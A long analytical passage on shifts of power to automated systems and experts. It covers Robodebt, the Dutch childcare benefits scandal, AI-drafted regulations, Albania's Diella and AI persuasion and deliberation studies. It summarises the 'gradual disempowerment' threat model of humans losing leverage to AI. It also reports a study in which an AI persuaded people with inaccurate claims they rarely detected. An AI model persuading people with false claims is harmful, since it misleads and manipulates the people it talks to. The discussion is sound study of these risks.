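People could correct the figures, but the department made this hard. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

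### How Parliament missed its chance

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The royal commission thought a bill to change it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. But the proposal prepared for Cabinet a few weeks after the memo said no legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the government would assess income the same way as before.

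The legal experts were right, and following their advice would have brought the scheme before Parliament, but officials and ministers wanted the savings. The anti-corruption commission later found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says there wasn't enough admissible evidence to refer either of them to prosecutors. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed failings in the departments for his not realising that the advice was misleading.

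Once the letters went out, the government had plenty of warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups publicised false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and said the system hadn't changed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal | Social Services gave him a new, favourable legal opinion and an untrue account of the old one |
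| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those people's debts and kept using the method |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for one woman's debt | The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end her court case |
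| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed with the critics | The government settled a second court case and stopped raising debts from averaging alone |

The Ombudsman, who should have been an effective check on the scheme, reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers used his report against their critics for the next two years.

The tribunal's failure is harder to explain, because people who appealed to it often won. Unlike the Midlands motorway objectors, they could show that the official method was wrong and get their own debts changed, but they had almost no way to challenge the method's use on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so the next person to receive a letter was unlikely to know about them. The department could have appealed and got a clearer ruling, but it never did.

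Two women changed this by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019, where it risked a public ruling against the whole method. The government conceded the second case that November, more than four years after the scheme began.

### What the inquiry added

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) reports that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 the government promised to refund this money and cancel the remaining debts.

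In June 2021 another judge approved a further A$112 million for people who had joined a class action. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. In his summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), he wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

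Labor promised a royal commission into Robodebt during the 2022 election campaign, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and set one up after winning. The commission had roughly the powers that Weber wanted for parliamentary committees. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses in hearings that it streamed online. In July 2023 it reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that welfare fraud, which ministers had talked about for years, was tiny.

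The commission's documents gave the claimants grounds to argue that officials had known they were acting unlawfully, or hadn't cared. The government settled a second time, for up to A$548.5 million, nearly five times the first amount, so no court has ruled on that argument. Compensation makes up A$475 million of the new settlement. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of what they lost. Several people killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices, and some bereaved relatives can also claim.

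Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and payments for individual assessments should begin in mid-2028. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also made 57 recommendations, including that agencies tell people in plain language when a decision is automated, give them a clear way to have it reviewed, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Anyone who had seen Robodebt's rules in 2015 could have found the error with simple arithmetic.

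### The Dutch parents

The Dutch government pays much of the cost of childcare for working parents, usually in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they qualified. A harsh law and the conduct of officials did more harm to these parents than the algorithm that many accounts blame.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share lost the whole benefit. For example, if a family's bill was €10,000 and the state paid €9,000 of it, parents who fell €200 short of their €1,000 share had to repay the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading for years and dropped it only in October 2019.

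The tax authority's conduct made things worse. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters for mistakes on their forms and stopped their benefits without giving reasons. In a well-known 2014 case, it cut off about 300 families because it suspected the childcare agency they used. It also misled the judges. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the head of the Council of State's judicial division told a parliamentary committee that the authority had always said parents would get a payment arrangement. But it often ignored the guidelines on what people could afford.

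The software came in at an earlier stage. From 2013 a risk model scored each application on how likely it was to contain errors, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The officials could not see why the model had given an application a high score, so they couldn't tell a parent what she needed to explain.

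The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it didn't decide how much anyone had to repay. Under a more lenient law, a parent with a wrong score might only have had to spend an evening looking for receipts. Officials could still have ruined families without the model, as they did with the 300 who used the suspected agency. But the model exposed foreigners to a harsh law more often than it did citizens. Nobody can say exactly how many victims would have escaped if officials had picked files at random.

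Elected politicians share the blame with the tax authority. Parliament had passed the law, and many of its members had demanded a tougher line on fraud. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a committee of MPs found that ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament had all played a part. A second inquiry, summarised in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), found that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced help for people who struggled with forms, just as stricter laws made their mistakes more costly. Politicians chose the harsh policy themselves, rather than having the decision taken from them by experts, and the parents who bore the consequences had little chance to be heard.

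A few members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL got the policy reversed after years of asking for documents that the authority didn't want to release. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the committee's report, came out that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, still won the election two months later and stayed in office.

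Compensation took even longer. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a ministerial letter published in the Dutch government's gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen). Every parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. The average was about €40,400 and the total over €1.7 billion, according to government answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Some parents were still waiting for a decision on further losses, more than a decade after the authority began treating families like theirs as fraudsters.

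Both cases support the weak inevitability thesis to some extent. The Australian government repeatedly received legal advice against its method, and abandoned the method only when it was about to lose in court. The Dutch tax authority did not change course on its own either.

### Machines that draft laws

Robodebt applied a formula to people's records, but newer AI systems can also write text, so officials have started using them to help make the rules. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, collect examples from several countries. One is a 2023 city ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which they say was the first law written entirely by AI. It stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. A councillor had asked ChatGPT to draft it, and he told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously.

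The councillors still deliberated in the relevant sense, because they could read the text and vote it down. Lobbyists and civil servants have long written bills for politicians to introduce. It would be more worrying if members voted on texts that nobody had read closely, and AI makes that easier because it can produce more text than a council can check.

Schneier and Sanders also report that the French government has built a model to help with amendments to bills. By the end of 2024, they write, a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States said they used AI, and another two-fifths were considering it. These figures are weak evidence of how much power AI has, since one assistant may use it to correct spelling and another to decide which voters' letters the legislator sees.

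In July 2025 the Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* described a presentation by the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump. The presentation proposed using AI to review about 200,000 federal regulations, identify those that no law required, and eliminate about half of the total by January 2026. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. But a housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times, and the White House said that it had not approved any single plan.

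The transportation department, whose rules cover the safety of planes, cars and pipelines, wants AI to write rules as well as remove them. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reports that officials planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. One presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the department only needed rules that were good enough, not perfect or even very good ones.

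Before an American agency can issue most rules, it has to publish the proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons. A major rule also goes through the White House's cost-benefit review. People harmed by a rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency's reasons are inadequate. Repealing a rule usually involves the same steps. These requirements protect deliberation better than a human signature does, because they force an official to answer objections. They will protect it less if agencies leave it to AI to read the comments and write the answers.

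### An office in Abu Dhabi and a minister in Tirana

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Its AI system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws from day to day, and suggest changes. At the launch, the government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent, but nobody had measured the effect.

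Under the UAE's constitution, the cabinet drafts federal laws, the rulers of the seven emirates approve them, and the president issues them. The Federal National Council discusses bills but can't block them. The rulers appoint half of its members, and voters chosen from an official list elect the other half. AI can't displace much democratic deliberation in such a system, just as the Soviet planning network couldn't have. AI might make the rulers better informed, or let them change laws faster than the people affected can object.

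In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Officials had launched Diella that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about who wins government contracts and make them completely free of corruption.

Albania's president issued a decree making Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, the "virtual minister", rather than appointing it as an ordinary minister. A human politician is therefore legally responsible for whatever it does. Using software to compare bids might make bribery harder, but somebody still has to choose how much weight to give to price, quality or local jobs, and a corrupt official could set those weights to favour a friend. In December 2025 prosecutors put the head of the agency that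 had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

| | What officials announced | What they were known to be using | Who is responsible for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US housing department | AI review of regulations | A tool that had reviewed over 1,000 sections | The department's head, subject to public comment and the courts |
| US transportation department | AI drafts of most new rules | AI drafting of at least one unpublished rule | The department's head, subject to public comment and the courts |
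| United Arab Emirates | AI that tracks laws and proposes changes | A new office to build and run the system | The president and the other rulers |
| Albania | AI decisions on public contracts | An assistant that helped people obtain documents | The prime minister |

In all four cases AI had less power than the announcements suggested, and someone could be held to account for the result. But that person may have little influence over what the system does. Dutch officials were responsible for the high-scoring files they examined, although nobody had told them what the score meant.

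AI probably affects more people through routine decisions than through lawmaking. Schneier and Sanders describe how American insurers use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment for patients on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, and how a new government program pays technology companies to find wasteful treatments and refuse approval for them. The government says that a qualified clinician must make the final decision on any refusal. But the companies earn more when they save more, so they have a reason to hire clinicians who agree with their software. The government chose that incentive, which would matter just as much if the companies reviewed every request by hand.

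### Would people give AI a seat in parliament?

Some surveys suggest that many people would accept AI in place of some legislators. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* asked people in 11 countries about giving some seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of people in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States were against.

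That question combines two proposals, so someone who thinks politicians are overpaid might agree because of the first half. The wording also left out who would build the AI and how anyone could vote it out. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, when most respondents had never had a conversation with a capable AI system.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 60 per cent of Americans said AI should play no role in making decisions about how to govern the country, but about 70 per cent wanted it to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. The Australian and Dutch governments would have described their own systems as doing much the same thing. Most respondents had probably never received a letter from such a system. They might reasonably want a machine to look for fraud but not to decide who owes money.

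These surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether support is rising. Like the surveys about government by experts, they may partly measure what people think of politicians, because a real member of parliament can easily seem worse than an imaginary AI that has no party and never lies.

### Who made the decisions about AI in 2026?

Governments also had to decide what AI companies could do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and nobody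 can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

An elected president made this agreement, so it had some democratic authority. But legislators didn't vote on it, and it gives the public no way to challenge a company that ignores it. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since one national law could be easier to comply with than fifty state laws. Still, the president offered it a promise instead of the law it had asked for, so it would be wrong to describe this as technical experts defeating politicians.

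States had already been passing laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Elected legislatures passed both laws, after companies and their critics lobbied over the wording of public drafts. The governor of New York then negotiated changes that brought the state's law closer to California's, so the public process did not settle everything.

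According to Schneier and Sanders, the president issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to restrict what states could do to protect consumers and patients from AI. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but he can have federal lawyers challenge it in court and threaten to withhold money from the state.

On 5 October 2026, six days after the accord, the New York City Council held a public hearing on the risks of AI. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the witnesses included people from AI companies and employees who had recently left them. Like the Cambridge councillors who questioned Harvard's biologists in 1976, the members heard experts disagree in public. But Cambridge could stop an experiment inside the city, while New York's council has no comparable power over a model trained in another state. New York State has more power,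 because its attorney general can sue a company for breaking the RAISE Act and seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

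## How much can the earlier cases tell us about AI?

Austrian voters could stop the Zwentendorf power station because it stood in Austria and needed political approval to start. AIDS patients could change drug trials because researchers could not run the trials without them. These precedents are useful for thinking about AI only if the people it affects have similar leverage, and writers on AI disagree about whether they will.

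### Lepore's artificial state

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026), the historian Jill Lepore argues that machines owned by corporations are taking over public debate and much of the work of government. In an interview with TPR (*Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, 2026), she called the result "government by machine instead of government by consent". She thinks most of it happened by accident. For example, pollsters switched from knocking on doors to telephoning because it was more efficient, and nobody was harmed.

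Lepore's history of campaign data begins in the late 1950s. Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) notes that parts of it will be familiar to readers of *If Then*, her 2020 book about the Simulmatics Corporation. The company, founded in 1959, used old opinion polls to sort American voters into 480 types and estimate how each would react to an issue. In 1960 it advised John F. Kennedy's campaign that he would gain by openly confronting anti-Catholic prejudice. Kennedy did so, but his advisers could have concluded this without a computer. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970. By 2026, Lepore writes, campaigns were using AI to analyse voters and write tailored advertisements, and voters were asking chatbots how to vote.

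This is good evidence that campaigns have long wanted to predict voters, but weaker evidence that prediction damaged democracy. A candidate who learns from a poll that farmers are worried about debt may represent them better than one who guesses. Lepore accepts this, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*. She objects to campaigns that collect data instead of talking to people. Like the readings from Stafford Beer's household meters, the data show how people react but not why.

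She also distinguishes older government computing from what came later. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she describes census tabulating machines and Social Security numbers as part of how modern governments work. She dates the present era from about 2000, when technology companies adopted a libertarianism that later led their leaders to see themselves as above the state. That distinction is sensible, but it means we can learn little from the older machines about the danger that worries her most. Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* calls it "a short hop" from Howard Scott's Technocracy movement to today's technology billionaires. But unlike the billionaires, who own their industry, Scott's followers never controlled one.

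Lepore told Harvard that the artificial state "isn't inevitable". Her best recent evidence is the fight over AI data centres. She says voters of all parties have been removing officials who approve them. Data centres need land and electricity, so local people have some of the leverage that Cambridge had over Harvard's laboratory. But a company refused by one town can build in another, and people can argue for months about water and electricity without discussing what AI should be allowed to decide.

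Reviewers have mostly praised Lepore's book, with some reservations. In *Rule by automation*, Szalai (2026) finds its picture of the liberal state close to sentimental, since a badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close probably isn't moved by the ritual. This is a fair objection to any history of decline, which has to describe accurately what there was to lose. Szalai also doubts that technology executives would behave better if they understood their favourite novels. The Indian Express' *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State* calls the book "not strictly a work of history" because half of it is about science fiction. According to Szalai, Lepore uses that half to argue that the artificial state is bound to collapse. That argument also treats an outcome as inevitable, which novels can't establish.

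### When a state no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that history is a poor guide to AI. It argues that people influence governments not only through votes and protests but also because governments need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out the law. This second influence is easy to miss because it has always existed. A government that treats too many people badly runs short of money or soldiers. If AI did most of this work, governments would lose a reason to look after their citizens, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, and elections could continue but matter less and less.

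New York's firefighters had influence when they bargained over staffing and shifts because the city could not fight fires without them. If machines could have put out the fires, the city would have had less reason to bargain. AIDS patients would have kept their influence, because researchers have to give a drug to people to find out whether it works in them.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with "rentier states", whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. These governments can ignore ordinary citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists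 dispute this. The comparison is therefore more worrying for countries where democracy is already weak.

Human officials do not always protect the public. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out a cruel order. But Prussian officials also ignored Frederick the Great's decree to free the serfs, which an obedient machine would have carried out.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this kind of scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. In his view, it shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have usually fought over important technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

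Jedlička is right that the scenario needs more conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They think AI would weaken it because pressure in one part of society spreads to others. For instance, voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, and companies that profit from AI would then spend some of those profits persuading it not to. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe a mechanism, whereas James Burnham's failed forecasts mostly extended the latest trend.

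"Gradual Disempowerment" claims that those who resist pressures to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is more plausible for companies than for countries. A firm with higher costs than its rivals may go bankrupt, but a country can give up a technology and survive, as Austria did with nuclear power.

The main disagreement is about whether people will use their leverage before they lose it. Jedlička thinks they may, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, like depositors who ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Protests against data centres fit this idea. But expectations can also speed up the loss of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers more dependent on AI.

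### Electric motors and cautious institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and putting those products to use in organisations. The last step is often the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, while people keep control by limiting, monitoring and auditing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* also rejects the idea of a sudden break, tracing it to science fiction of the 1990s, though that origin doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

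Several earlier cases support the slower view. San Francisco and Pittsburgh never managed to use their housing models, and civilian agencies gave up program budgeting within about six years. Robodebt is a counterexample. The Australian department went from first trials of income averaging to large-scale use in less than two years, and ignored legal advice on the way. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations being afraid of mistakes, but Robodebt's mistakes mostly harmed benefit recipients, not the officials who chose the method.

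Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will keep control of AI, the public may lose control of it and parliaments may lose influence. The research on reinforcement politics found that computers usually strengthened whoever already ran a city, which suggests that ministers and senior managers would benefit most from AI.

### Is AI different from a human expert?

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that includes a chapter by Eri Bertsou and co-authors comparing AI with human experts. The comparison matters because almost all the evidence about technocracy concerns people, who have careers to protect and colleagues who may contradict them.

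AI can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier techniques. RAND's fire model could help decide where to place fire companies and nothing else. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about calculators, which did arithmetic but left people to decide when it was useful. AI's wider range weakens one of the best counterexamples to the inevitability thesis, the fact that agencies dropped program budgeting. They dropped it partly because it took too much skilled work, much of which AI could now do. Officials could even use AI to work out how many hospital beds are worth one school. The answer would be as political as it was in the 1960s, but they could get it in seconds and present it as analysis.

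Cost has a similar effect. The welfare models of the 1970s were expensive to run, and staff took a long time to learn them. Officials may give up such a technique even if nobody resists it. These cases count against the weak inevitability thesis, but they may not apply to a technique that is cheap and easy to use.

Speed is less new, since Robodebt already produced debts far faster than tribunals could correct them. AI could make this problem worse for safeguards that work afterwards, such as court cases and inquiries. Speed matters less when the safeguard has to come first, because a rule that needs a parliamentary vote can't take effect without one, however quickly a machine wrote it.

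Many AI systems are also hard to understand, and Pournaras and colleagues note that these systems often can't easily explain why they took an action. The Dutch officials who investigated childcare benefits couldn't see why their model had given a family a high score. Human experts can be hard to understand too, but a committee can question an official under oath and punish a lie. A chatbot will also give reasons if asked, but they may not be what produced its answer. In one respect, software is easier to examine than a person. An investigator could have run the Dutch model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's nationality, to see whether the score changed. Legislators can require that outsiders get the access they need to run such tests.

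Private ownership is a bigger change. Neff (2025) reports in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, the rented computing power on which most AI runs. Commercial firms also sold policy models in the 1970s, but when members of a congressional committee distrusted the MATH model of food stamps, the committee built a simple model of its own. Few legislatures could afford to build a rival to the best AI systems. If every ministry and opposition party rents the same two or three models, they may also lose the open disagreement among experts that helped outsiders in Cambridge and in the AIDS trials.

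Replacing officials with automated systems has a clear precedent. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that such systems handle unusual cases badly and make it harder to tell who is responsible. This happened in Australia, where automation removed the official who might have noticed that a person had worked for only half the year. But no earlier government replaced most of its officials, so we can't infer from the Australian case what would happen if one did.

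We also cannot assume that people who like government by experts will like government by AI. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* raises the concern that citizens who are used to deferring to officials and experts are ready to defer to machines. But König analysed survey data and found that a technocratic idea of democracy did not explain greater acceptance of AI in politics. Acceptance was higher among people who thought any system was fine if it gave people what they wanted.

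### Can AI out-argue people?

The experts in the earlier cases often won by making other people's arguments look ignorant, whereas AI might just be better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, first published their results in June 2026 and have since revised them.

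In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group's effect with the effect of a non-political chat.

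| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

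AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

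The effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people, typically ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But people who talk to a chatbot every day could be influenced again each time, and nobody yet knows whether the effects build up.

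The participants were also paid for their attention, which voters are not, and they talked to strangers. Each conversation had only one persuader, so nobody heard an opponent point out the false claims. That makes the experiments a better model of a private chat than of a public debate. Parliaments have long capped members' speaking time, and the test with shorter, slower messages suggests that a similar rule could remove AI's advantage in a written public debate. Such a rule would be hard to enforce in a voter's private conversation with an AI.

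Changing people's minds is part of democratic deliberation, so a persuasive AI isn't necessarily bad for it. Who can use the best models, and what their owners allow them to argue, matters more. Tailoring messages may matter less than Simulmatics hoped. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychology were much more persuasive, while another found only a small effect.

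There is no close precedent for a technical system that can persuade people individually to accept its recommendations. RAND's formula could not do this, and a city could refuse to use it.

### Cheap expertise for citizens

In many of the earlier cases, officials had experts that ordinary people lacked. AI might change this. For example, a woman could give a chatbot her Robodebt letter and payslips and ask what was wrong. The chatbot would probably spot that the department had spread her wages over months when she had no job, and it could help her write the appeal.

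The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem* (2026) makes the same point about elections, where AI can give a candidate with little money campaign materials that only richer rivals could once afford. It can also help a foreign intelligence agency write false stories in another country's language. Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Sorota think AI could explain bills in plain language and summarise thousands of public comments.

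But expertise was only part of what people lacked. The Midlands motorway objectors had expert witnesses and still lost, and Robodebt recipients who won their appeals couldn't stop the department from using the method. A chatbot would have helped more people appeal, which might have forced the department to change sooner, but it couldn't have given them a ruling that applied to everyone.

AI can also help people to deliberate with each other. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

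1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. The system drafts several statements that the group might accept, and predicts how each member would rank them.
3. It shows the group the statement with the most predicted support.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The result is promising, but the advantage is small, and it is easier for a group to agree on a paragraph than on a budget.

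Larger discussions need other methods. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes platforms where thousands of people can propose ideas and approve or reject each other's proposals. Nobody can read everything, so an algorithm has to choose what each person sees and how to summarise the discussion. Grossi says researchers have hardly studied which algorithms to use.

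How a platform chooses which ideas to show can matter as much as an election rule. Suppose 60 people approve of ideas A and B, and the other 40 approve of C and D. If the platform shows the two most popular ideas, it shows A and B, and the 40 see nothing they support. If it tries to represent everyone, it might show A and C. American reformers made a similar choice when they replaced ward councillors with citywide ones. But voters in Des Moines and elsewhere knew that their election rules were changing, while people using a platform may never learn what its rule is.

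Some critics accept AI as an aid to discussion but don't want it to produce binding decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that citizens in a democracy should share equally in controlling the state, and that a system that worked out what they wanted and acted on it could not guarantee this. Even if it summarised everyone's views perfectly, nobody would have voted for the result. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that governments can use digital tools to monitor their opponents. A record of everything a citizen approved or rejected would help them do this.

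The critics' position has a drawback. A platform that can't make binding decisions is safe for democracy, but officials can also ignore it. The Danish citizens' panels could only advise, and parliament stopped paying for them.

### What can one reversal prove?

Suppose someone thinks shifts of power to experts are equally likely to be inevitable or to depend on what people do. She gives each shift a 10 per cent chance of reversal if such shifts are inevitable, since she expects some setbacks even then, and a 50 per cent chance if they depend on what people do. These numbers are invented to make the reasoning easier to follow.

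She then picks a case at random and finds that citizens reversed it. She would expect 10 reversals in 100 cases where the shift is inevitable and 50 in 100 cases where it isn't. Only 10 of those 60 reversals come from the inevitable group, so the probability that the shift is inevitable falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

But if she went looking for a reversal, she would have found one either way, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. Most real histories probably fall in between. The table includes an example where historians write about every reversal but only one in five of the shifts that lasted.

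| How she found the case | Chance that it is a reversal if shifts are inevitable | Chance if they are not | Probability of inevitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all cases | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| At random from what historians wrote about | 36% | 83% | 30% |
| By looking for a reversal | 100% | 100% | 50% |

This is a problem for one argument for Lepore's optimism. The NetGalley description of her book points out that people have dismantled other terrible systems, including feudalism, fascism and slavery. But that list includes only systems that people dismantled, and a list of those that nobody has managed to dismantle might be just as long.

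The selection of cases can also mislead in the other direction, by making harm look more common than it is. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal are famous because they did so much harm, whereas a benefits office that tried an algorithm and quietly dropped it is unlikely to face a public inquiry. The University of California's study of 42 cities is better evidence in this respect, because the researchers did not choose cities based on who had gained power there.

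How a case was chosen matters much less for testing the strong inevitability thesis. Zwentendorf is evidence against that thesis no matter how it was chosen, but it doesn't show how often countries manage a reversal.

A finding about an older technique also applies to AI only if the same mechanism is at work. Suppose the woman in the example picked her case at random, so that she now gives inevitability a 17 per cent chance for older techniques. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI works in the same way, and otherwise goes back to 50 per cent, her estimate for AI is

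0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 50% ≈ 37%

The 40 per cent should vary from case to case. It might be high for the Dutch risk scores, which officials couldn't explain, and low for program budgeting, which agencies dropped partly because it was so much work. Someone certain that AI will end governments' need for human cooperation would put it near zero for every case that turned on a strike or a boycott. She might change her mind if a government automated most of its work and still answered to its citizens, but not if she saw more examples of successful strikes.
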